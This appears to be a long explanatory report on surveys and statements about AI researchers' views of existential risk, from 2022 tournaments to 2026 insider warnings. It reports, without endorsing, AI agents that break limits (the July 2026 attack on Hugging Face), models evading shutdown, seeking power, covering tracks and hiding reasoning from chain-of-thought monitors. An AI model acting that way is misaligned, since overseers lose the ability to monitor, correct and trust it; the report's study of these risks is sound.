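Researchers may also have thought of an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of Field's respondents expected drives for self-preservation, although most of them didn't know the name for the argument. Among Gates's interviewees who had never heard of AI alignment, 30 (roughly 53%) found the argument for it valid once they heard it, compared with about 63% of those who had heard of alignment. Familiarity seems to make only a small difference. Similarly, in the 2023 survey of published researchers, the median estimate of the risk was somewhat higher among people who had thought a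 lot about the subject.

LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, two of the best-known doubters, have debated the argument in public for years, so unfamiliarity cannot explain their doubts. Knowing the argument is also not enough to make someone act on it, as Bengio's delay after reading Russell's book shows. In Gates's sample, people at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the arguments, so the best researchers are not necessarily the least worried. However, Gates tested many such relationships, and some would turn up by chance.

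A better way to separate the two explanations is to give people the arguments and see whether their views change. Field tried this by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four passages. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading a few pages also teaches people much less than studying the field would.

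Gates's interviews may have had more influence. Five to six months later, 51% of the interviewees who answered a follow-up email said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. However, a "lasting effect" doesn't necessarily mean they became more worried, and Gates had no comparison group.

### The Harvard event

The Harvard event in March 2026 is a more direct measure of how hearing the arguments affects opinion, though few attendees were AI researchers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better because they learn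 from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. The median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose by about 6 percentage points to 56.9%. Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, by an average of 12 percentage points; 60% of them raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average increase was 3 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

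This partly supports Field's explanation, because people new to the argument became more worried when they heard it. But before the event, people who knew the subject well gave much the same estimates as newcomers. Afterwards they gave lower estimates than the newcomers did, the opposite of what Field found. One possible reason is that the newcomers had just heard a strong case for the first time, while the others already knew the replies to it.

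The newcomers may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. Nobody checked whether the change lasted, and there was no comparison group here either. Soares gave the talk and was one of the two people who wrote up the results. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject, and everyone had chosen to come. So the event is decent evidence that a persuasive talk can change the minds of interested members of the public, at least briefly, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if every machine-learning researcher read the safety literature.

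### The persuasion tournament

If people disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute held such a discussion in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the 169 participants were 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

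By the end of the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The tournament's figures of 6% and 1% are for extinction from all causes, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Neither pair of figures covers futures in which people survive but lose power, so the experts' 3% isn't directly comparable with the 5% from the survey of published researchers.

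Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. Part of the reason may be that no result will show who was right about 2100 while it still matters to the participants, so they lost little by keeping their opinions. Neither group could point to a better record, either. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall on 38 questions that already had answers. Both had underestimated progress in AI.

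Scott Alexander offered a simpler explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Many participants had probably never heard the arguments about AI before, and they had to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. Even a clever person might need more than a couple of months to absorb the arguments that way.

### Sceptics and worried experts

The institute ran a follow-up study relevant to this explanation in April and May 2023, shortly before Alexander's post that July. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, and had them discuss only AI risk for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

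The sceptics and the concerned group still hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because the risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

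Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. To show how much a good crux might matter, they describe a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a one-in-five chance of some good news. The news would lower this person's estimate to about 6%, and its absence would raise it to about 30%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates still average 25%, because someone who expected the news to move their estimate in a particular direction should have moved it already. By Rosenberg and colleagues' measure, even this crux is only 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

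One of the best cruxes they found was whether the evaluator METR, or a similar group, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence by 2030 would reassure the concerned group. But on average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030:

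| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and they gave fairly similar chances that it would eventually cause severe harm, defined as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. They disagreed about how soon the harm would come, with the concerned group placing most of the risk before 2100 and the sceptics spreading it over the next thousand years. They also differed on how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would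 respond.

The two groups reached these views from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from the fact that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species, such as most of the large mammals on several continents. They were also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. This difference probably best explains why months of argument achieved so little, since another theoretical argument won't persuade people who doubt that such arguments can predict the future.

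The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the general sort of real-world demonstration the sceptics had asked for, though it did not show everything the METR question required. Asking the same 22 people again would be useful. Both groups had also said they would find it very informative if people they respected changed their minds, so opinion might shift quickly once a few of those people did.

The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% understates their concern. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The study's definition of catastrophe was also narrow, covering only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy. It excluded a future in which people lived comfortably for ever but AI made all the important decisions.

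Rosenberg and colleagues chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the group is not a representative sample of the field. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, while all the concerned participants were experts recommended by people in effective altruism or at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The study therefore partly compares two communities with different habits of thought, and is less useful for explaining why two machine-learning researchers in the same department might disagree.

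### How the choice of people shapes the answer

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related work, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The table compares these estimates with those of other groups.

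| Group | Median | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 3% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 |
| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | 40–60% | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, with companies largely unimpeded |

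The outcomes, dates and wording differ, and wording can change such answers enormously. But the order is what one would expect from how people joined each group. Most people who work on preventing AI catastrophe do so because they already thought it fairly likely, so a high median among them is largely a result of who enters the field. Some readers of the summit survey also complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, and one organiser accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk.

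The safety leaders could still be right despite selection. Most of them have probably thought about the question for longer than the typical conference author, just as cardiologists know more about heart disease than other doctors. But people don't usually become cardiologists because they hold an unusual opinion about how common heart attacks are. Selection can also work in the other direction, since someone who believed AI would probably kill everyone might decide not to build it.

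Even within this group, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Some respondents thought extinction was unlikely and mainly expected disempowerment, which they defined in different ways. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was only about as strong as the one Field found for familiarity.

Estimates of the risk can also vary with a researcher's employer. In a 2021 survey of 44 people working on the long-term effects of AI, respondents from MIRI gave a median probability of 70% to an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems not doing what people intended. The median was 26% among those who named another employer.

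## Surveys of what researchers worry about most and want done

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk. Most surveys on this subject ask how likely a catastrophe is. In one of these, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that few researchers who give a 5% chance of such an outcome consider it their most pressing concern.

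### The University College London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 researchers and think theirs is the largest survey of its kind. They had no ready-made list of AI researchers, so they collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language from the preprint site arXiv, dated January 2020 to February 2024. The papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. They sent two reminders and offered no payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July.

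This population is broader than the ESPAI's, which consists of authors at a few leading venues. It includes scientists in other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI, although 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Respondents came from 92 countries, but only 8% worked in China, perhaps partly because the survey was available only in English.

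The main question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The table lists the eight most common worries, followed by four that are close to existential risk.

| Worry | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
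| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

More researchers named hype as their biggest worry than named existential risk. Each could name only one worry, and their answers varied so much that no worry got more than 11%. Not naming a risk therefore doesn't show that a researcher was unconcerned about it. The 3.4% who named existential risk should be compared with the 10.6% who named malicious use, rather than with 100%.

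The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Answers about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" went into a separate category from answers about extinction, although the ESPAI's question covers both. Existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment add up to 8.4%, or somewhat less if some answers were in more than one category, which would put them roughly level with misinformation. But categories about how people use AI can be combined too, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so loss of control would not come first under any reasonable grouping.

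Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, likewise writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and companies. Karanam takes this as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread beyond a small group in Silicon Valley, though it remains a minority concern.

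Karanam also says that the sorting involved subjective judgement. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report whether a second person would have sorted the answers the same way, which matters most for small categories. One respondent wrote that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". The team filed this under "safety", but someone else might have chosen existential risk. Many answers about misuse were vague about who would do what. Some of these respondents may have had engineered pandemics in mind, but one said that the problem was people using much "more 'stupid'" AI for their own benefit, not a rogue superintelligence.

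### How the 3% and the 5% fit together

A researcher can think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and still worry most about misinformation. Misinformation is already a problem, and the researcher may feel able to do something about it.

If the two surveys had reached people with the same opinions, about 50 of every 100 researchers would put the risk of extinction or something similar at 5% or more, and at most eight or nine would name existential risk, loss of control or disempowerment as their main worry. So at least 41 of those 50 would name something else.

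That is possible, but it is hard to square with a literal reading of the 5%. It would be strange to multiply 5% by eight billion lives, as some advocates of precaution do, and then name hype as the greatest worry. Most of these researchers must either not weigh dangers this way or not hold the 5% very firmly. The first explanation is plausible because people often worry less about remote dangers than about ones they can see. The second fits the evidence that estimates of extinction risk can change enormously with the wording of the question.

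The UCL result would probably not surprise Katja Grace, who writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that researchers commonly seem to express more concern about issues other than human extinction. A survey that asked the same people how likely extinction is and what worries them most would show how many of those who give extinction a 5% or higher chance also name it as their main worry.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. When they asked whether AGI was inevitable, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed, though they left respondents to decide what AGI meant. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of normal technology is also largely about how slowly AI will spread through society, and a list of worries can't show what researchers think about that.

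People who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). This fits Vael Gates's finding that expecting AGI is close to a prerequisite for concern. But expecting AGI is clearly not enough by itself, because most people who expected it had some other main worry.

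### The teams' criticisms of each other

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the ESPAI treats researchers as experts who can see the future, and that an organisation focused on existential risk runs it. They add that asking for a probability of extinction shows little about how uncertain researchers are or how much their views differ. Thomas Dietterich had made a related complaint to Scientific American when he declined to take part.

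The objection about prediction is fair, given how badly the 2023 respondents misjudged progress in mathematics. The objection about diversity is weaker, because AI Impacts published the full range of answers, from zero to very high. Both teams asked the questions that interested them, and the UCL team also has a point of view. It describes the 3% as "a corrective" to AI safety's focus on "long-term, speculative risks", which is roughly what one would expect from researchers who study technology's effects on society.

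AI Impacts makes four complaints about the UCL survey. It says that the response rate was only 4%, that the team apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, that it was not open about how it chose the population, and that it did not report trying to reduce or measure non-response bias. O’Donovan and colleagues put their response rate at 7.6%. The difference seems to come from what each side counts:

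| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the results | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The UCL team's figure counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4% figure matches the share included in the results. The last drop, from 5,318 to 4,260, accounts for the missing 20%. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. This is an ordinary ethical requirement and does not suggest that they threw out unwelcome answers.

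AI Impacts still had the higher response rate when both surveys are counted the same way. In 2023, 15% of the researchers it contacted answered at least one question, about twice UCL's rate, and 14% reached the end, more than two and a half times UCL's rate. It also compared people who replied with people who did not, a check the UCL team does not report. The complaint about openness is weaker now because the 2026 paper explains where the names came from.

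Non-response is unlikely to explain the 3%. If people whose main worry was existential risk had been only half as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 7%, still a small minority. There is no obvious reason why they would have been so reluctant, and O'Donovan and colleagues expect that people interested in this kind of question were more likely to take part.

### Benefits, speed and responsibility

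The UCL respondents were positive about AI overall: 87% thought its benefits outweighed or roughly equalled its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

Researchers and the public agreed much more about harms. Given a list, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from all over the world and the members of the public only from Britain, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no large differences between British researchers and the rest.

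Tech Brew (2025) reports that, despite their enthusiasm for AI, more of the researchers disagreed (four in ten) than agreed (29%) that it should be developed as quickly as possible. About three in ten took neither side. Disagreeing does not imply wanting a pause, since someone happy with the speed in 2024 could easily have disagreed. In the ESPAI the year before, slightly more people had wanted faster progress than slower, but "somewhat faster" is well short of "as quickly as possible".

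Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible and also more likely to worry about existential risk. Those who wanted speed were not necessarily the ones who worried, but the result shows that expecting very capable machines can lead to impatience as well as fear, as it did with I. J. Good in 1965.

The survey also asked about several policies and about who should be responsible for AI:

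- Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects in the real world.
- Only one in four would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted some limit, such as the creator's permission or a way to opt out.
- A majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.
- Most wanted advanced AI models to be open source.
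- They were keen on government funding for AI in healthcare and education, and much less keen on funding for military AI.

Someone could support almost all of this without believing in existential risk. The answer on open source goes against one of Geoffrey Hinton's main recommendations, since he thinks releasing the weights of large models is crazy. The survey didn't define "open source", and some respondents may have meant something less than publishing the weights. Even so, most researchers probably wouldn't have given this answer if they shared his fear of what attackers could do with such models.

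Researchers in companies were more likely than other researchers to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main concern (7% versus 4%) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9% versus 7%).

### Other surveys of researchers and experts

In 2025 AAAI published a survey of 475 people. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Because this judgement concerns only one method, a respondent could expect a new idea to produce AGI within ten years and still be among the 76%. The figure therefore doesn't conflict with the 51% in the UCL survey who called AGI inevitable, and it is even weaker evidence about whether AGI would be dangerous.

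When asked to choose between two priorities, 77% of the AAAI respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. A researcher who simply wanted reliable medical software would also choose the first option, so the 77% figure doesn't measure support for caution about extinction. It does suggest that most of these researchers don't share the stated goal of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is to build AGI.

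Luye Bao and two colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers, and found five. O’Donovan and colleagues give the size of each:

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
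| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was "ambivalent", meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. Similarly, many ESPAI respondents who expected a good outcome on balance still gave a real chance to a terrible one. UCL's question about the balance of risks and benefits can hide this view, because a researcher who thinks both are enormous and one who thinks both are trivial could each answer that they are about equal. However, only 8% of the scientists Bao and colleagues contacted took part. Their survey also covered AI's effects on society in general, so "high risks" need not include extinction.

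The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared the public's views with those of 1,013 people it described as AI experts. The experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation. Together with the UCL results, this is fairly good evidence that researchers can think well of AI and still want limits on the companies that build it.

Surveys can also ask about each danger separately. MIT Sloan describes a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts, from several countries, assessed a range of AI risks and rated catastrophic ones as far above the level that people normally tolerate. These included the use of AI to design bioweapons, and mass harm from advanced systems whose goals conflict with people's.

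The UCL question let respondents choose only one top worry, while experts in the Delphi study could rate misinformation and catastrophe as equally serious, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The choice of participants probably also explains some of the difference. Organisers of Delphi studies usually look for people who know the subject well, and people who have studied AI risk are more likely than the average conference author to think it serious.

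### The survey reported in November 2026

On 7 November 2026, Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI, the most capable models. He took this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

These results do not establish a steady rise in support for slowing AI, because the survey questions differed. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% wanted slower progress; in 2024, 40% opposed developing AI as quickly as possible; and in 2026, more than half wanted to slow or stop development of the most capable models. The ESPAI asked about the speed of AI progress in general over five years, and a researcher who wants faster progress in medical imaging could also want OpenAI to slow down. The 2026 result also combines people who would like a little more testing with people who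 want a ban.

Sandle's summary of the finding does not give the number of researchers, the exact question or the organiser, so the figure can't show that opinion has changed since 2024. If the organisers had mainly invited people interested in AI safety, for example, they could have found a majority for slowing down in 2024 as well.

Opinion may well have changed, given that AI has become much more capable and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The best test would be for AI Impacts to repeat its 2023 question about the preferred speed of progress, with the same wording and the same kind of sample. Its unpublished 2024 round could also show whether opinion had begun to change before the events of 2026.

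## Warnings from researchers inside AI companies

Few of the researchers in University College London's 2024 survey named existential risk as their main worry. A year later, most members of a much smaller, more specialised group ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In the summer and autumn of 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies raised this concern publicly, and some of the companies slowed parts of their work.

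### Machines that do AI research

In August and September 2025, Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that help to build better AI systems. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report that 20 of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Most expected it to come in roughly three stages:

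1. AI makes human researchers faster, mainly by writing code, while people direct and check the work.
2. AI carries out parts of a project alone, and people choose the overall direction.
3. AI runs whole research cycles without help, and people become the bottleneck.

Each system could then design a better successor, which could do the same. This is called recursive self-improvement, and if it becomes fast enough, it is what I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion".

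Whether AI progress would speed up depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a model, and each model does research twice as fast as the one before. If every improvement needs the same amount of research, the next three take 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, and however many followed, they would all come within two years of the start. If every improvement needs three times as much research as the last, the next three take 18, 27 and about 40 months, so progress slows down rather than exploding.

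Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned limits on data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with ideas worth pursuing, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Later evidence on this is mixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight research tasks. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that two leading models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

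In 18 interviews, people said automated research would make every other danger from AI worse. In 17, they feared AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Six interviewees worried that whoever automated research first would gain a lead nobody could close. Someone could hold any of these views without expecting human extinction.

The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, or through recommendations and personal contacts. They also discussed this risk at length with participants before asking how it compared with others. The interviews are more useful for showing why people disagree.

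### The divide between companies and universities

Researchers at the companies mostly thought that steady improvement of existing methods would be enough to automate AI research. Those at universities more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. Exceptions included a professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing a doctoral student's work and a company researcher who expected change to be gradual and easy to observe.

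Everyone from the frontier companies said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work and felt encouraged to do so. By contrast, one doctoral student said that people who raised the subject at universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics were afraid of losing funding. Vincent Conitzer remembers a similar atmosphere among academics at Asilomar in 2017.

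The two groups explained the divide differently. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Geography may matter too. A professor from China told Field that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. Some interviewees with European perspectives described similar scepticism.

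The divide could also grow. Of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models internal if they could speed up AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies did keep them internal, university researchers would have to judge the danger by looking at weaker models than the ones that worried their colleagues in industry.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

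The interviewees disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if an AI system crossed them. One objection was that defining a limit more precisely makes it less relevant to the danger it is meant to capture. "Pacing the Frontier", a staff statement published on 28 July 2026, avoided this dispute by proposing no limit.

The signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities might then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on tools and rules that would let the world control how fast automated AI research advances. The tools might include ways to verify that a rival had slowed down.

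The AI workers wanted the option of slowing down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gives the number of signatories on the first day, and the statement's own website lists 1,171. They included some of the most senior scientists in the industry:

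- **OpenAI:** Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist, and Mark Chen, chief research officer
- **Anthropic:** Dario Amodei, chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, chief science officer
- **Meta:** Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI
- **Google:** Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety and alignment and co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*

The statement doesn't mention extinction, and the signatories who added comments gave widely varying reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must slow down to survive, while Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about governance and the public interest. The signatures are good evidence that many people who build AI think it could move too fast to control, but they don't show how many expect a catastrophe. Thousands more people work at these companies, and nobody knows how many of them saw the statement and chose not to sign.

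Signing was probably easy at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies publicly supported the statement. It may have been harder at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation was itself more dangerous, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Zhao's signature is therefore better evidence of a sincere opinion than most.

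### The warnings of September 2026

On 6 September 2026, Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*, an essay about the next few years of AI. He wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

Pachocki's most specific warning was about monitoring. OpenAI's main method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki gave three reasons the method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with conversations and tool use, much of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it out.

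Pachocki concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed "for much longer". He gave no probability of disaster. He still saw a strong argument for training smarter models quickly, because people would need them to defend against dangerous AI. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

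Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but he did not accuse the companies of faking it.

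That same evening, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He considered the risks from current AI low, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

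Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects similar posts by other current and former staff. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely literal extinction was, but he saw many ways for AI to turn out badly and called the pace "frankly terrifying".

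Paul Christiano, who had once thought a sudden loss of control unlikely, gave his warning the same week, as he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent. Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gives two main reasons for his alarm. The first is that once AI could do all AI research, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the transformer was invented. The second is that companies train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. He expected that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, they would permanently lose control of it and "most people could die".

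That summer's attack on Hugging Face strengthened both men's arguments. Pachocki used it as an example of agents that respected a limit on manipulating people but broke other limits. Christiano cited recent incidents as evidence that the danger was no longer just theoretical.

The numbers from these warnings are easy to confuse, because they describe different events:

| Source | Estimate | Event | Period |
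| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger, September | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Christiano, September | 4% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 1 year |
| Christiano, September | 15% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 3 years |
| Christiano, November | 1 in 3 | A superintelligence exists that could overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 year |

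The last figure, from an interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, is the chance that such a system will exist, not the chance that it will overthrow anyone. Christiano's September figures imply that the danger rises over time. If control is not lost in the first year, the chance of losing it in the next two years is about 11.5%, or roughly 6% a year. He described the numbers as a way of expressing his beliefs and did not claim to have a model that could produce precise estimates.

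### Replies from doubters

Many replies were about Hubinger's number. Jake Gold, a software engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate. Like Narayanan and Kapoor in 2024, Gold argues that there is no track record on which to base such a number. Bryan Cantrill, another engineer, thought it irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear. Gold's objection applies much less to Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, a matter Hubinger is well placed to know about.

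In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The prediction was wrong, which is a good reason to be wary of confident dates from insiders. It is a weaker objection to Christiano, who gave a 15% chance over three years and said that full automation could take several months or several years.

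Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to argue the opposite, and that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports his criticism and a different objection from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Bessent's argument is about whether slowing down would work, so someone who agreed with Hubinger about the risk could accept it.

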